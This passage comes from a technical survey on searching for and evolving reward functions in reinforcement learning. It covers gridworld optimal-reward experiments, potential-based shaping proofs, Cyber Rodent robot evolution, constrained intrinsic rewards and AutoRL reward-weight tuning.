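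The grid is the same, but two of its corners now contain boxes, which gives six possible arrangements. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent has to eat on that step because the food escapes once the box is fully open. An open box closes with a probability of 0.1 per step.

In one condition, closed boxes contain food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, life lasts 20,000 steps and there is no food in the first half, so nothing the agent does in that time can raise its fitness. These were the best of the 54,000 reward functions in each condition:

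| Situation | Food throughout | No food in first half |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

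A box is half-open only when the agent has just opened it, so both reward functions encourage the agent to open boxes. When food is available throughout, opening a box earns a positive reward. When there is no food in the first half, opening a box only makes the loss smaller, but an advantage of 0.04 per opening is enough for the agent to learn the habit when no other activity earns a higher reward.

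With the best task reward, the agent mostly waits near one box until it closes, which takes ten steps on average. The best reward overall leads it to go back and forth between the boxes and eat from both. In most arrangements this yields more meals, because walking to the other box takes less time than waiting. The higher reward for eating when both boxes are open probably helps, because it also reinforces opening the other box.

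The condition with no food in the first half gives the clearest evidence that the reward for opening boxes helps later. For 10,000 steps, agents with the best reward practised finding and opening boxes. They can't have done so because they had learned to associate boxes with food, since they had not yet eaten. Once food appeared, they ate at a nearly constant rate. Agents with the best task reward ate slowly at first and improved only as they learned that opening boxes led to food.

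A potential-based shaping reward would have been less useful here. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that adding one is equivalent to giving the learner different initial value estimates, which experience gradually overwrites. Singh and colleagues argue that such a reward for handling boxes would help only if its effect lasted until the food arrived.

They conclude that no sharp line separates extrinsic motivation, such as working for food, from intrinsic motivation, such as playing with a box for its own sake. Both are inborn rewards that improve fitness, and they differ in how directly they do so. Even eating improves fitness indirectly, by making offspring more likely. This is a convincing account of how such rewards could arise, but the experiment doesn't show that Harlow's monkeys enjoyed puzzles for this reason.

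### Worms that the agent can't see

In the first two worlds, the extra reward saves time, but in the second 2010 experiment, the learner has a flaw that more time would not correct. The world is a three-by-three grid whose walls turn each row into a corridor with a dead end on the right. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the agent can see it only from the same square. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors and stays there until eaten.

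The agent counts how often each action has led to each result, builds a model of the world from these counts and plans with it at every step. The model assumes that only the agent's current observation matters for what happens next. This assumption is false because the worm can't be in a corridor the agent has visited since its last meal, and the agent keeps no record of which corridors those are.

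The reward has the two weights described earlier, one on eating and one on a bonus for actions the agent hasn't taken recently. Only their ratio and signs matter to this agent, so the researchers sampled points on a circle instead of a full grid of values. The results are averages over 200 lives of 10,000 steps each.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on the bonus | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
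| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Task reward | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With the task reward, the agent typically eats one worm and then gets stuck, because its model predicts food where it found food before. With the best reward, it eats nearly seven times as many worms as it would by behaving randomly. It also eats about 376 times as many as with the task reward, but that comparison is less informative because the task-reward agent fails almost completely. The model is just as wrong with the best reward, but the large bonus keeps driving the agent out of corridors it has just searched.

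Even with the best reward in the set, the agent falls far short of the best possible behaviour. An agent that remembered which corridors it had already searched would need about 8.7 steps per worm, including the step on which it eats, and would eat about 1,150 worms in its life. The reward therefore provides roughly a third of the benefit that memory would. Part of the remaining shortfall probably comes from the bonus, which also rewards the agent for walking into walls and trying to eat where there is no worm, as long as it hasn't done so recently.

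In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis generalize this and claim that well-designed internal rewards can help agents with limited abilities perform better. If they are right, an evolved reward reflects the learner's limitations as well as its environment. An agent that could remember which corridors it had searched would have much less use for the bonus.

### How the best reward changes with the length of life

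Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, directly tested the effect of lifetime in a world with fish and bait. The world is again a six-by-six grid with walls. The top right corner has an endless supply of worms, and the bottom right corner an endless supply of fish. The agent can eat worms where it finds them, or carry one at a time to the fish and use it as bait to catch a fish. Eating a worm adds 0.04 to fitness, and eating a fish adds 1.

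Eating worms is easy to learn because the agent only has to find the right corner and stay there. To fish, it has to pick up a worm, carry it past the walls without eating it, eat the fish and go back for another worm. The Q-learning agent needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish.

Each candidate reward function gave one number for having just eaten a fish, one for having just eaten a worm and one for all other steps. Each number could take 39 values, which made 59,319 combinations. Sorg searched them by brute force for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, at intervals of 1,000. He compared the results with those of a task reward that kept the fitness measure's differences between fish, worms and nothing. For each lifetime, he shifted all three of the task reward's numbers by whichever constant gave the best result, so this reward could also make the agent explore.

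| Lifetime in steps | Best reward for a worm | Best reward for a fish | Main food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12,000 | Slightly positive | None | Worms |
| 12,000 to 25,000 | Strongly positive | Strongly negative | Worms |
| 26,000 and longer | Strongly negative | Strongly positive | Fish |

In medium-length lives, the best reward punishes the agent for eating fish, although a fish adds 25 times as much to fitness as a worm. An agent that lives for 20,000 steps could learn to fish, but would have too little time left to make up the fitness it lost while learning. In longer lives, the best reward punishes the agent for eating worms, so that it saves them for bait.

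A rough calculation gives a similar turning point. An agent that eats a worm on every step gains 0.04 per step. A fishing trip takes at least 12 steps (five moves each way, one step to pick up the worm and one to eat the fish), so fishing yields at most 0.083 per step. If fishing starts after 12,000 steps, its total catches up with that from eating worms at about 23,000 steps. The actual change came later, at 26,000, plausibly because the agent acted at random one step in ten and made mistakes.

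Random actions are worse for an agent that fishes than for one that eats worms. One of the six actions is to eat, so if a tenth of its actions are random, a fishing agent accidentally eats its bait on about 8 per cent of five-move trips. If half are random, it does so on about 35 per cent. Sorg found that the more an agent explored at random, the longer its life had to be for the best reward to favour fishing.

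The best reward did better than the task reward at every lifetime length, but its lead was small up to 25,000 steps. Agents with the task reward didn't gain from fishing until lifetimes reached 40,000 steps, so the search helped most by making fishing worthwhile in much shorter lifetimes. Beyond 40,000 steps, the lead stayed at about 450 units of fitness, equivalent to 450 fish.

The lead did not grow with longer lives because both agents had learned to fish by then, and one had started sooner. As a share of total fitness, the lead shrinks, as the advantage of the click reward did in the dial example. The reward that works best in a 25,000-step life would do worse than the task reward in a 50,000-step life, because the agent would keep avoiding fish and gain at most 2,000 units from worms, while the task reward leads to fishing by then.

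### What the researchers chose in advance

Near-exhaustive search leaves little doubt about which reward functions on the list do well. It can also reveal patterns that an ordinary evolutionary search might miss, such as the narrow range of useful thirst penalties. But the researchers chose the list, which limits what they can claim to have discovered.

In the boxes world, the reward could depend on whether a box was half-open but not on where the agent was, so the search could easily produce a reward for opening boxes but not one for standing in a particular corner. In the worm world, Singh and colleagues included the bonus for neglected actions because they expected systematic exploration to help, and the search gave it a large weight. This is good evidence that selection would favour a preference for novelty if the agent already had a signal for it, but not that selection would create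 the signal.

The lists were also coarse. If each of the seven entries in the boxes table could take equally many values, 54,000 candidates would allow fewer than five values per entry. The researchers picked these values after trying various rewards in the same world. They also set the probability of a box closing so that running between the boxes would work better than waiting at one. These choices are reasonable in a demonstration, but they make the size of the gains a poor guide to what a search would achieve in a world its designers had not adjusted.

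The environments varied little, too. The boxes world had only six arrangements, so a sample of 200 lives repeated each one about 33 times. Averaging over so many lives reduced the effect of luck but didn't test the reward in unfamiliar surroundings.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning gives designers the common advice to use the reward to specify what a robot should achieve, not how. Singh and colleagues, who include Barto, still consider this wise for rewards written by hand, because agents often learn to collect rewards for intermediate steps without reaching the goal. Their own rewards contain knowledge about how to get food, and they credit the extensive search for making this work. The thirst experiment supports them, since most people who thought of rewarding water could not have known that 0.04 was the right amount.

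### Genetic programming instead of a list

Listing every candidate reward becomes impossible when the reward can depend on more information. If a reward in the hungry-thirsty world depends on the agent's position as well as its hunger and thirst, its table needs 144 entries. Even with two possible values per entry, there are $2^{144}$ tables, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$.

*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) replaced the list with genetic programming, so this search has generations and offspring. It uses PushGP, which evolves programs that work on a stack, a pile of numbers where the program adds and removes items at the top. The computer reads each program from left to right. It puts numbers and inputs on top of the stack and applies operations to the numbers already there. For example, + replaces the top two numbers with their sum.

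In a constructed example, thirst is 1 if the agent is thirsty and 0 otherwise, and hunger is defined the same way. The program "thirst 0.04 × hunger 0.01 × + negate" then gives −0.05 to an agent that is both hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 to one that is only hungry. These are the values that exhaustive search found for a hungry agent. If mutation changes 0.04 to 0.4, the penalty for thirst becomes ten times as large. If mutation removes a number that an operation needs, the system skips that operation. Random changes can therefore make a Push program useless, but they rarely stop it from running. This avoids one of the problems that Bolouri and colleagues have with random edits to Python code.

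Each evolved program served as the reward for Q-learning agents in the hungry-thirsty world, and their average number of meals across different arrangements of food and water was the program's fitness. Niekum varied the information available to the program:

| Inputs to the reward program | Result |
|---|---|
| Hunger and thirst | Better than the best reward from exhaustive search |
| Hunger, thirst and the agent's position | Slightly better still, after a slower start |
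| The same, with two or four random numbers added | Progress slowed relatively little |

In the first case, hunger and thirst have only four combinations, so any program that uses just these two inputs is equivalent to a table of four numbers. The improvement therefore can't come from programs being able to express more reward functions. Niekum attributes it to finer values, which the exhaustive search couldn't reach because it tried only a fixed list of numbers. A second search, using a finer list around the first winner, might have found them too.

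The second case is a better test, because a full list would be impossible. The search with position as an input trailed the search with two inputs until about the tenth generation, then overtook it. Food and water change location between environments, but position can still be useful because both are always in corners. For instance, a program could reward an agent for leaving the middle of the grid. The improvement was slight, so this experiment is stronger evidence that the search can cope with more inputs than that the extra inputs are worth having.

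The random numbers tested whether evolution could ignore irrelevant information, and it largely did. Niekum takes this as a sign that the method may work in larger problems. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a random number is easy to recognize as useless. An input that correlates with food in most environments but misleads the agent in others would be harder to handle.

The longer article, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, also covers changing environments and short lives. In his bibliography of genetic programming, W. Langdon describes the evolved program's output as an addition to the usual reward. He considers the gain statistically significant but slight when the world stays the same, and larger when the world changes or the agents' lives are short. This fits the fish-and-bait results, since a changing world and a short life both give the agent less time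 to benefit from what it has learned.

In a brief 2011 summary, Niekum, Spector and Barto repeat the case for the method and refer to their full report for the results. Their evidence therefore comes from one small world where the task reward already works fairly well, if it makes the agent explore. Genetic programming can search a much larger set of rewards than anyone could list, but in the unchanging version of that world, the larger set contained little that was better.

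## Evolved shaping rewards and experiments with robots

The gridworld searches could choose any reward, so the best one found could lead a learner to pursue something other than food. Potential-based shaping restricts the outer loop to choosing a potential $\Phi$, and the agent receives its task reward plus $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ at each step.

Engineers accept this limit because freely chosen shaping rewards often go wrong. In *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability*, Elfwing (2007) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a target. They gave it extra reward for every action that brought the bicycle closer and no penalty for moving away. At first, the cyclist learned to ride in tiny circles near the start.

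### Why the additions cancel

Suppose a path has three states, A, B and C. C is the goal, where the trial ends, and reaching it gives a task reward of 10. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potentials are 2 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C. The step from A to B then adds $0.9\times5-2=2.5$, and the step from B to C adds $0.9\times0-5=-5$. The second addition comes one step later, so its discounted value at the start is $0.9\times(-5)=-4.5$. The total added from the start is therefore $2.5-4.5=-2$, the negative of A's potential.

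The sum is the same for every route that starts at A. The table compares this with a cyclist-style bonus, which adds 2.5 for each step from A to B and subtracts nothing for going back.

| Behaviour from A | Task reward alone | With the potential | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to C | 9 | 7 | 11.5 |
| Wait one step in A, then go to C | 8.1 | 6.1 | 10.35 |
| Move between A and B for ever | 0 | −2 | 13.16 |

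The potential lowers every total by 2, so going straight to the goal is still best. With the bonus, it is best never to arrive. In general, the additions over $n$ steps sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\,[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The agent can't change $\Phi(s_0)$. The other term disappears if the final state has a potential of 0, or if life never ends. If the trial ended for good at B, the agent would keep its 2.5, and the guarantee could fail.

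In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that such additions preserve the best policy, and traced some well-known shaping failures to rewards without this form. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of addition can make the learner's best policy worse at the original task. In a particular environment, other changes may be harmless, such as lowering the reward for an action that was already a bad choice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterizing all reward changes that preserve the best policies.

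### What a potential can't change

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved the result that Singh and colleagues cited in their discussion of food boxes. It follows from the Q-learning rule. Let one learner receive the shaping reward and start with estimates $Q(s,a)$. Let a second learner receive only the task reward but start with $Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)$. After the same experience, both make the same correction:

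$$r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)-Q(s,a)=r+\gamma\max_b Q'(s',b)-Q'(s,a)$$

The potential adds the same amount to every action's estimate in a state, so it doesn't change which action looks best. If both learners choose actions by the differences between their estimates, as most do, they behave identically throughout their lifetimes.

An outer loop that evolves a potential therefore evolves the agent's initial value estimates. Good estimates speed up learning and bad ones slow it down, but neither changes the agent's goal. A freely evolved reward can change the goal, which is a danger if the task reward was right and a benefit if it was wrong.

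In simulations by Griffioen and colleagues, agents decided for themselves when to mate. When the agents learned from the obvious reward, which was based on energy, they lost interest in mating, so learning worked against evolution. The researchers solved this by adding a reward for mating that was always positive. Potential-based shaping can't do this, because if the best way to gain energy doesn't include mating, it still won't after shaping.

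### Evolving the potential and the learning settings together

Ng and colleagues' theorem doesn't specify which potential to use. Elfwing, Uchibe, Doya and colleagues (2008), in *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, used evolution to choose it. In the first of their two tasks, mountain car, the car's engine is too weak to drive it straight out of a valley, so the learner has to rock the car back and forth to build up speed. In the second, a robot has to find and capture battery packs.

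The genes are real numbers. Some set the parameters of a function that assigns each state a potential. Others set the learning rate, the amount of random exploration and other settings of the learning algorithm, including $\lambda$, which controls how far back through its recent steps an agent assigns credit for a reward. The agents learn with Sarsa($\lambda$), a relative of Q-learning that updates each estimate using the action the agent actually takes next.

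Elfwing reports that in mountain car, the best evolved solution improved early performance more than tenfold and reached reliable behaviour more than 60 times as fast. Evolution also soon removed almost all random exploration and settled on a low $\lambda$.

The path from A to C suggests why those settings go with a good potential. Suppose the potential of each state equals the most reward an agent can still expect from there, which is 9 for A and 10 for B. The shaped reward is then $0.9\times10-9=0$ for going from A to B, $10-10=0$ for going from B to C, and $0.9\times9-9=-0.9$ for waiting in A. Because the agent gets a negative reward immediately after any mistake and zero after a correct move, it doesn't need to explore much or carry credit back over many steps. Elfwing cites an analysis by Laud and DeJong, who measure the number of decisions an agent makes before it gets accurate feedback,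 which is 1 with a perfect potential.

However, a perfect potential already contains the solution to the task. If every generation faces the same valley, the outer loop can store much of the solution in the genes and leave the learner little to discover. The 60-fold gain also excludes the computation used by the search and combines the effects of shaping and better learning settings. The result is good evidence that evolution can find a useful potential for a known task, but weak evidence about how it would do on a new one.

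The guarantee is also incomplete if the discount factor, which Elfwing counts among the learning settings, evolves as well. The theorem compares policies under a single discount factor, and an agent that discounts later rewards more heavily may have a different best policy, with or without shaping.

### Shaping for many tasks

Matthijs Snel and Shimon Whiteson studied potentials that help an agent with tasks it hasn't met. In *Multi-Task Evolutionary Shaping Without Pre-Specified Representations* (2010), they evolved a potential across a set of related tasks and let evolution choose which state features the potential and the value estimates should each use. Earlier researchers had chosen both sets of features by hand.

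The two functions need different information. For example, in a series of mazes, the exit might move between mazes but always have a lamp above it. Within one maze, the agent's position is enough to learn the way out, so position is a good basis for value estimates. A potential based on position would be useless in the next maze, while one based on the brightness of the light would help in all of them.

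Snel and Whiteson defined this difference formally, and their evolutionary feature selection picked the features that the definitions predicted. It selected features whose meaning stays the same across tasks for the potential, and features that matter within a task for the value estimates. Using an indirect measure of fitness gave similar performance with much less computation.

In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Snel and Whiteson (2011) compared several kinds of potential and found that the most intuitive one isn't always the best. They also found that choosing the right features improved generalization across tasks. In a 2014 article, they reported that the best kind of potential depends on both the domain and the learning settings.

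Gradient-based meta-learning can also find such a potential. *Learning Task-Distribution Reward Shaping with Meta-Learning* builds on MAML, a method that uses gradient descent to prepare a network for fast learning on new tasks. In its experiments, the learned shaping outperformed Snel and Whiteson's 2014 method and, in grid mazes, shaping designed by hand. If other researchers can reproduce this, evolution is no longer the better method where gradients are available. It is still an option where they aren't, for example when fitness is the number of times a robot mates.

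### Letting a robot colony do the selecting

Kenji Doya and Eiji Uchibe's Cyber Rodent project set out to study the origins of reward in robots that, like animals, have to survive and reproduce. The Cyber Rodent is a two-wheeled, rat-like robot, 22 cm long and weighing 1.75 kg. It has a wide-angle camera and infrared distance sensors, and it recharges by latching on to battery packs with its magnetic jaw. Two robots mate by exchanging their genes over an infrared link. The project had four robots when Elfwing finished his thesis.

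In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival* (2011), Elfwing and colleagues had only four robots, too few for a population, so they gave each one a subpopulation of virtual agents that take turns controlling its body. A small inherited network selects whether an agent looks for batteries or a mate. The agent learns both behaviours during its lifetime, using an evolved shaping potential for each, and the other learning settings evolve too.

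The agents have no fitness score. An agent can have offspring only by mating with an agent that is controlling another robot at the time. The chance that a mating produces offspring depends on the agent's energy level, so capturing batteries helps an agent reproduce.

In simulation, this arrangement did about as well as ordinary selection by a central program, and better at first. An earlier version from 2005 had shown that such a colony selects for mating. Its agents mated more often than agents that a central program had selected for capturing batteries, but they captured fewer batteries.

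As in the 2008 work, evolution soon eliminated random exploration. Across 20 simulation runs, agents that mated more often also had lower values of $\lambda$. Elfwing interprets this as a sign that better shaping reduces the need to carry rewards back to earlier steps. The correlation fits that explanation, but he estimated the quality of the shaping from the number of matings, which other inherited differences could also affect.

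The potentials for mating varied between runs. Elfwing suggests that what the agents learn and how their ability to learn evolves affect each other. This is plausible, since the best way to approach a partner depends on how the partner behaves. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends the shaping guarantee to multiple learners. Potential-based shaping doesn't change a game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies where no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. If a game has several equilibria, shaping may still influence which one the agents learn.

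In its first study of mating, in 2004, the team concluded that robots needed special actions lasting several steps to learn to mate. Elfwing later called this conclusion premature, because ordinary actions worked once the team had changed the learning algorithm and given it a finer representation of the robot's surroundings. A shaping reward can likewise look essential because it makes up for a weak learner.

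### Internal rewards that set the goals

Other robot studies used evolution to set what the robot would pursue. In the mid-1990s, Mark Humphrys simulated a house robot with several jobs, such as cleaning up dirt. Several Q-learners shared its body, each with its own reward, and competed at every step to choose its action. In the method he called W-learning, each learner bid according to how much it expected to lose if another learner chose. A genetic algorithm searched for good reward sizes, scoring the robot as a whole.

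For a single learner, multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the best policy. In Humphrys's robot, it also multiplies the learner's bids by ten, so that learner controls the robot more often. The evolved reward values therefore set the priorities among the jobs. They would be hard for a designer to work out by hand, because the right size for one reward depends on all the others.

In 2007, Massimiliano Schembri, Marco Mirolli and Gianluca Baldassarre divided a simulated robot's life into childhood and adulthood. During childhood, the robot learned skills from internal rewards supplied by an evolved network. As an adult, it received external rewards for tasks and learned which skill to use when. Only its adult performance counted towards fitness.

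Selection could thus favour an internal reward for a skill that was useless until later, as in the boxes world where food appeared only in the second half of life. Here, however, the evolved reward was a neural network that had to train several skills, and it was not limited to a preset list of candidates. The result is therefore harder to interpret than a table with seven entries, but it is better evidence that evolution can build a reward for practice.

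### Internal rewards under external constraints

Unconstrained internal rewards bring back the cyclist's problem. A robot that gets a reward whenever it sees a battery pack can earn a lot of reward by parking in front of one. Uchibe and Doya address this by having the robot maximize its internal reward while keeping its external rewards above set minimums.

Uchibe and Doya (2009), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards*, describe the method. Let $\theta$ be the numbers that define the robot's policy, $\rho_1(\theta)$ its average internal reward per step, and $\rho_2(\theta),\dots,\rho_m(\theta)$ its average external rewards. The robot has to solve

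$$\max_\theta\ \rho_1(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho_i(\theta)\ge G_i\ \text{ for } i=2,\dots,m$$

where the experimenter chooses each threshold $G_i$. The robot learns in repeated rounds:

1. It acts for a while and estimates each average reward, together with its gradient, the direction in which changing $\theta$ would raise that average fastest.
2. If all the external averages are above their thresholds, it moves $\theta$ along the gradient of the internal reward.
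3. If an external average has reached its threshold or fallen below it, the robot first removes the part of the internal gradient that would change that average. It also adds a correction that brings the average back to the threshold.

For example, suppose $\theta$ consists of two numbers and the internal gradient is $(2,-1)$. If the rate of battery captures has the gradient $(0,1)$, following the internal gradient would lower it. Once captures are at the threshold, the robot changes $\theta$ along $(2,0)$ instead. It still earns more internal reward, and its rate of captures stays the same to a first approximation.

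Adding all the rewards together doesn't have this effect. In a test with three states and three actions, one action gave an internal reward of 2 and external rewards of 1, −1 and 0. The sum is 2, so a learner that maximized the sum favoured this action and broke the second external constraint. A learner using the constrained method found the best policy that met all three constraints.

Uchibe and Doya also simulated a robot arm with an internal reward for getting close to any of four objects. Without constraints, it learned to touch the objects. With thresholds of 0, it learned after about 1,000 trials to avoid the object that gave a negative external reward. When they raised the threshold for touching to 0.5, it learned to touch only the object that gave a positive external reward. The behaviour depends heavily on a number that the experimenter picks. The constraint also doesn't encourage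 a robot to exceed the threshold, so it is more suitable for needs such as staying charged than for tasks where more is always better.

In *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning* (2008), Uchibe and Doya combined this method with evolution on three real Cyber Rodents. The robots shared a 6 by 5 metre field with four obstacles and many battery packs. The external rewards concerned collisions, recharging and mating. The genes defined an internal reward that the robot computed from its sensors. In the conference version, Uchibe and Doya (2007) let a robot mate only if it satisfied some of its constraints, and its fitness then influenced how its genes changed.

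The robots evolved internal rewards for seeing battery packs and other robots, and these rewards encouraged them to approach both. All three robots learned to forage within about 130 minutes and then captured enough batteries to keep running. Without constraints, a robot with such a reward only wandered.

This is more direct evidence than the 2011 work provides, because the rewards evolved on physical robots. It also shows that the internal reward was not sufficient on its own. The robots had external rewards for batteries and mating from the start, so evolution only had to find what was worth approaching on the way. Kanagawa and Doya's simulated agents achieved more, because they evolved a desire for food without any task reward.

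### What real robots add

Training a real robot with an evolved reward tests whether the search has exploited a mistake in the simulator. On a real robot, shadows and reflections affect the camera in ways the simulator's programmer may not have expected, wheels slip, and a reward that depends on a small sensor reading may respond to noise. Elfwing and colleagues ran this test in both of their studies. With the 2008 foraging solution, learning on a real Cyber Rodent did not differ significantly from learning in simulation. The 2011 study found similar results for foraging and mating on two real robots.

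These tests support the evolved potentials, but they mainly check the simulator. Evolution had already taken place, so the tests showed only that its best result still worked when transferred to the robots. Real trials are slow and therefore few, so the lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence of equal performance. Elfwing describes validating his methods in hardware as the main unrealized goal of his thesis, citing the difficulty of keeping robots charged for long periods and the time that learning and evolution take.

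The learning time alone rules out most searches on physical robots. If each candidate needed 130 minutes to learn to forage, three robots running continuously in parallel would take nine days to complete 100 generations of three candidates each. Singh and colleagues' search of 10.8 million lifetimes would take the same three robots about 890 years. Later searches for robot navigation rewards also did most of their training in simulation.

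The 2005 version got around this by evolving its agents for 40 generations in simulation, then for about ten more on three real robots. Average fitness rose significantly on all three. The robots had learned their basic behaviours in advance, and evolution changed only how they switched between those behaviours and how long they recharged. The experiment therefore shows that selection can work on real robots, but it does not show that selection can improve a reward there.

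Wear makes comparisons between candidate rewards less fair. If a motor weakens during the experiment, rewards tested later score worse than equally good ones tested earlier. No two robots are exactly alike either, so a reward may score higher because it was tested on a better robot. Repeating each lifetime on every robot would separate these effects, but with three robots it would triple the time.

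Chance also has a large effect on selection in small colonies. In a standard model of selection, individuals reproduce one at a time in proportion to their fitness, and each offspring replaces a random member of the population. If one of three robots has a reward that makes it 10 per cent fitter than the other two, that reward has a 37 per cent probability of spreading to the whole colony, only slightly more than the 33 per cent it would have with no advantage. If 33 of 99 agents have that reward, the probability is 96 per cent.

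Virtual agents make the population larger, but each robot can run only one of them at a time, so the colony can't show what happens when dozens of individuals compete for food, form groups or choose among many partners. Kanagawa and Doya modelled their later simulated worlds on this kind of evolution. Four robots could not have reproduced the split between fearful and sociable prey, which arose in those worlds among hundreds of individuals.

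## Automated reward search in deep reinforcement learning

From 2018 on, researchers at Google, DeepMind and Intel searched for rewards for deep neural networks, which have several layers and can learn directly from camera images or hundreds of joint readings. Such an agent meets too many situations to list in a table. Deep networks also learn slowly, which limits how many rewards the outer loop can try. In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) trained each agent for 5 million steps, which took about 12 hours and produced a single measurement of fitness. At that speed, testing each of Singh and colleagues' 54,000 rewards once would take 100 machines 270 days.

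Most of these researchers therefore searched much smaller sets of rewards. They listed a few reward terms by hand, used the outer loop only to set their weights, and trained many candidates at once.

### Weights for a navigation reward

Chiang and colleagues wanted a wheeled robot to drive through office buildings without hitting anything. In their point-to-point task, the robot has to reach a nearby goal, sometimes around a corner, and fitness is how often it succeeds. In their path-following task, it has to pass a series of waypoints, and fitness is the share it reaches. Both measures are sparse, meaning that an untrained robot rarely scores anything and so has little to learn from.

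The reward for the point-to-point task is a weighted sum of six terms. The search arrived at these values:

| Event or condition | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| Each step | −0.446 |
| Each metre between robot and goal, per step | −0.333 |
| Collision | −0.120 |
| Each unit of turning speed, per step | −0.153 |
| Each metre between robot and nearest obstacle, per step | +0.671 |
| Reaching the goal | +16.081 |

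In each trial, an optimizer set the reward weights, and a new agent trained with them on a simulated floor of 23 by 18 metres. The optimizer then received the agent's fitness. The first 100 trials used random weights. Later trials used CMA-ES, the evolution strategy that Abrantes and colleagues used for comparison. It draws new candidates near the best ones so far. After 1,000 trials, Chiang and colleagues fixed the best reward and ran a second search over the sizes of the network's layers. They report that training 1,000 agents took 12 days.

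In this reward, the penalty for a collision is only about a quarter of the penalty for a single step, though a designer would probably have made it large. Something else must therefore keep the robot away from walls, most likely the term that rewards distance from obstacles. In the path-following reward, which has only four terms, the collision penalty is nearly 1,000 times the step penalty.

As written, the point-to-point reward may have a loophole. If a run ends when the robot arrives, a robot that waits 1.1 metres from the goal with 2 metres of free space around it gains 0.53 points per step. After about 30 steps, or six seconds, it has earned more than the 16 points for arriving. The trained robots usually drove to the goal anyway. The outer loop only measures what learners do after 5 million steps, so it can keep a reward whose best policy would fail the task, as long as the learners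 don't find that policy.

Chiang and colleagues tested the finished agents in three simulated buildings 7 to 30 times larger than the training floor. The table shows how often the agents succeeded.

| Task | Searched reward and network | Hand-tuned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Path following | 98.7% | 88.3% |
| Point to point | 89% | 86.5% |

The larger gains in their abstract, 23 and 26 per cent, are relative improvements over conventional planners that don't learn. The gain over the hand-tuned agent was clear in one task and small in the other. The hand-tuned agent also twirled, alternating between driving forwards and backwards, although its laser sensor could not detect obstacles behind it.

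The improvement can't be attributed to the reward alone, because the second search also changed the network. After the reward search, the best path-following agent still showed signs of losing skills it had already learned, and this stopped only after the search over layer sizes. The first search could also influence its own measure of success, since it could set how close the robot had to come to a waypoint for it to count. The tests in new buildings are therefore a better guide than the training scores, which were 0.56 with the search and 0.26 without it.

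The agents also worked on a real robot, a Fetch, without further tuning. The robot followed an 80-metre path three times without a collision, and in four trials it got through a corridor only 30 centimetres wider than itself. It also avoided a person playing with a dog. It failed only when an obstacle, such as a human foot, was below its laser beam. These trials are good evidence that the policies transfer to a real robot, but Chiang and colleagues describe no such runs with the hand-tuned agent, so the trials don't show that the searched reward made the transfer easier.

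### Tuning the reward or tuning the learner

A researcher can use 1,000 training runs to search for a better reward function or to search for a better learning rate and other settings. Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) compared the two uses in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, training four simulated bodies: a four-legged "ant", a two-legged walker, a humanoid that has to run and a humanoid that has to stand up.

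The standard reward for these tasks is a weighted sum. It adds terms for progress and for staying alive, and subtracts terms for effort and, except for the walker, for impacts. The search changed only the three or four weights. Faust and colleagues ran it with two learning algorithms, SAC and PPO, and with two measures of fitness. One was the distance travelled or the height reached, and the other was the total standard reward.

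The outer loop chose reward weights with Gaussian process bandits, a statistical method that uses the results so far to estimate the fitness of untried weights and the uncertainty of each estimate. It then tries weights that could plausibly beat the best result. The loop had no parents or offspring, despite the word "evolving" in the paper's title. Each search trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time.

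With SAC, searching for a reward beat tuning the learning settings in all four tasks, on every measure of fitness used. With PPO, it did better only for the walker and the running humanoid. The running humanoid trained with SAC gained the most, travelling almost six times as far. Agents trained on reweighted rewards also collected more of the standard reward than agents trained directly on it with default settings. Singh and colleagues found the same result with meals in a gridworld.

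The table shows the weights that the search found for the running humanoid when fitness was distance.

| Term | With SAC | With PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Effort | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Impacts | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Staying alive | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The weight for progress is almost three times the weight for impacts with SAC, but less than a quarter of it with PPO. The best reward may depend on the learner, but each column comes from the best of up to 1,000 noisy training runs, so repeating a search might produce quite different numbers. The low weight for staying alive is more convincing, because all four searches for this task put it below 0.1.

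The method returns the best trained agent, which may have done well partly because of a lucky training run. Tuning the learning settings benefits from the same kind of luck, so the comparison between the two searches is fair, but it doesn't show how well another agent would learn with the winning reward weights.

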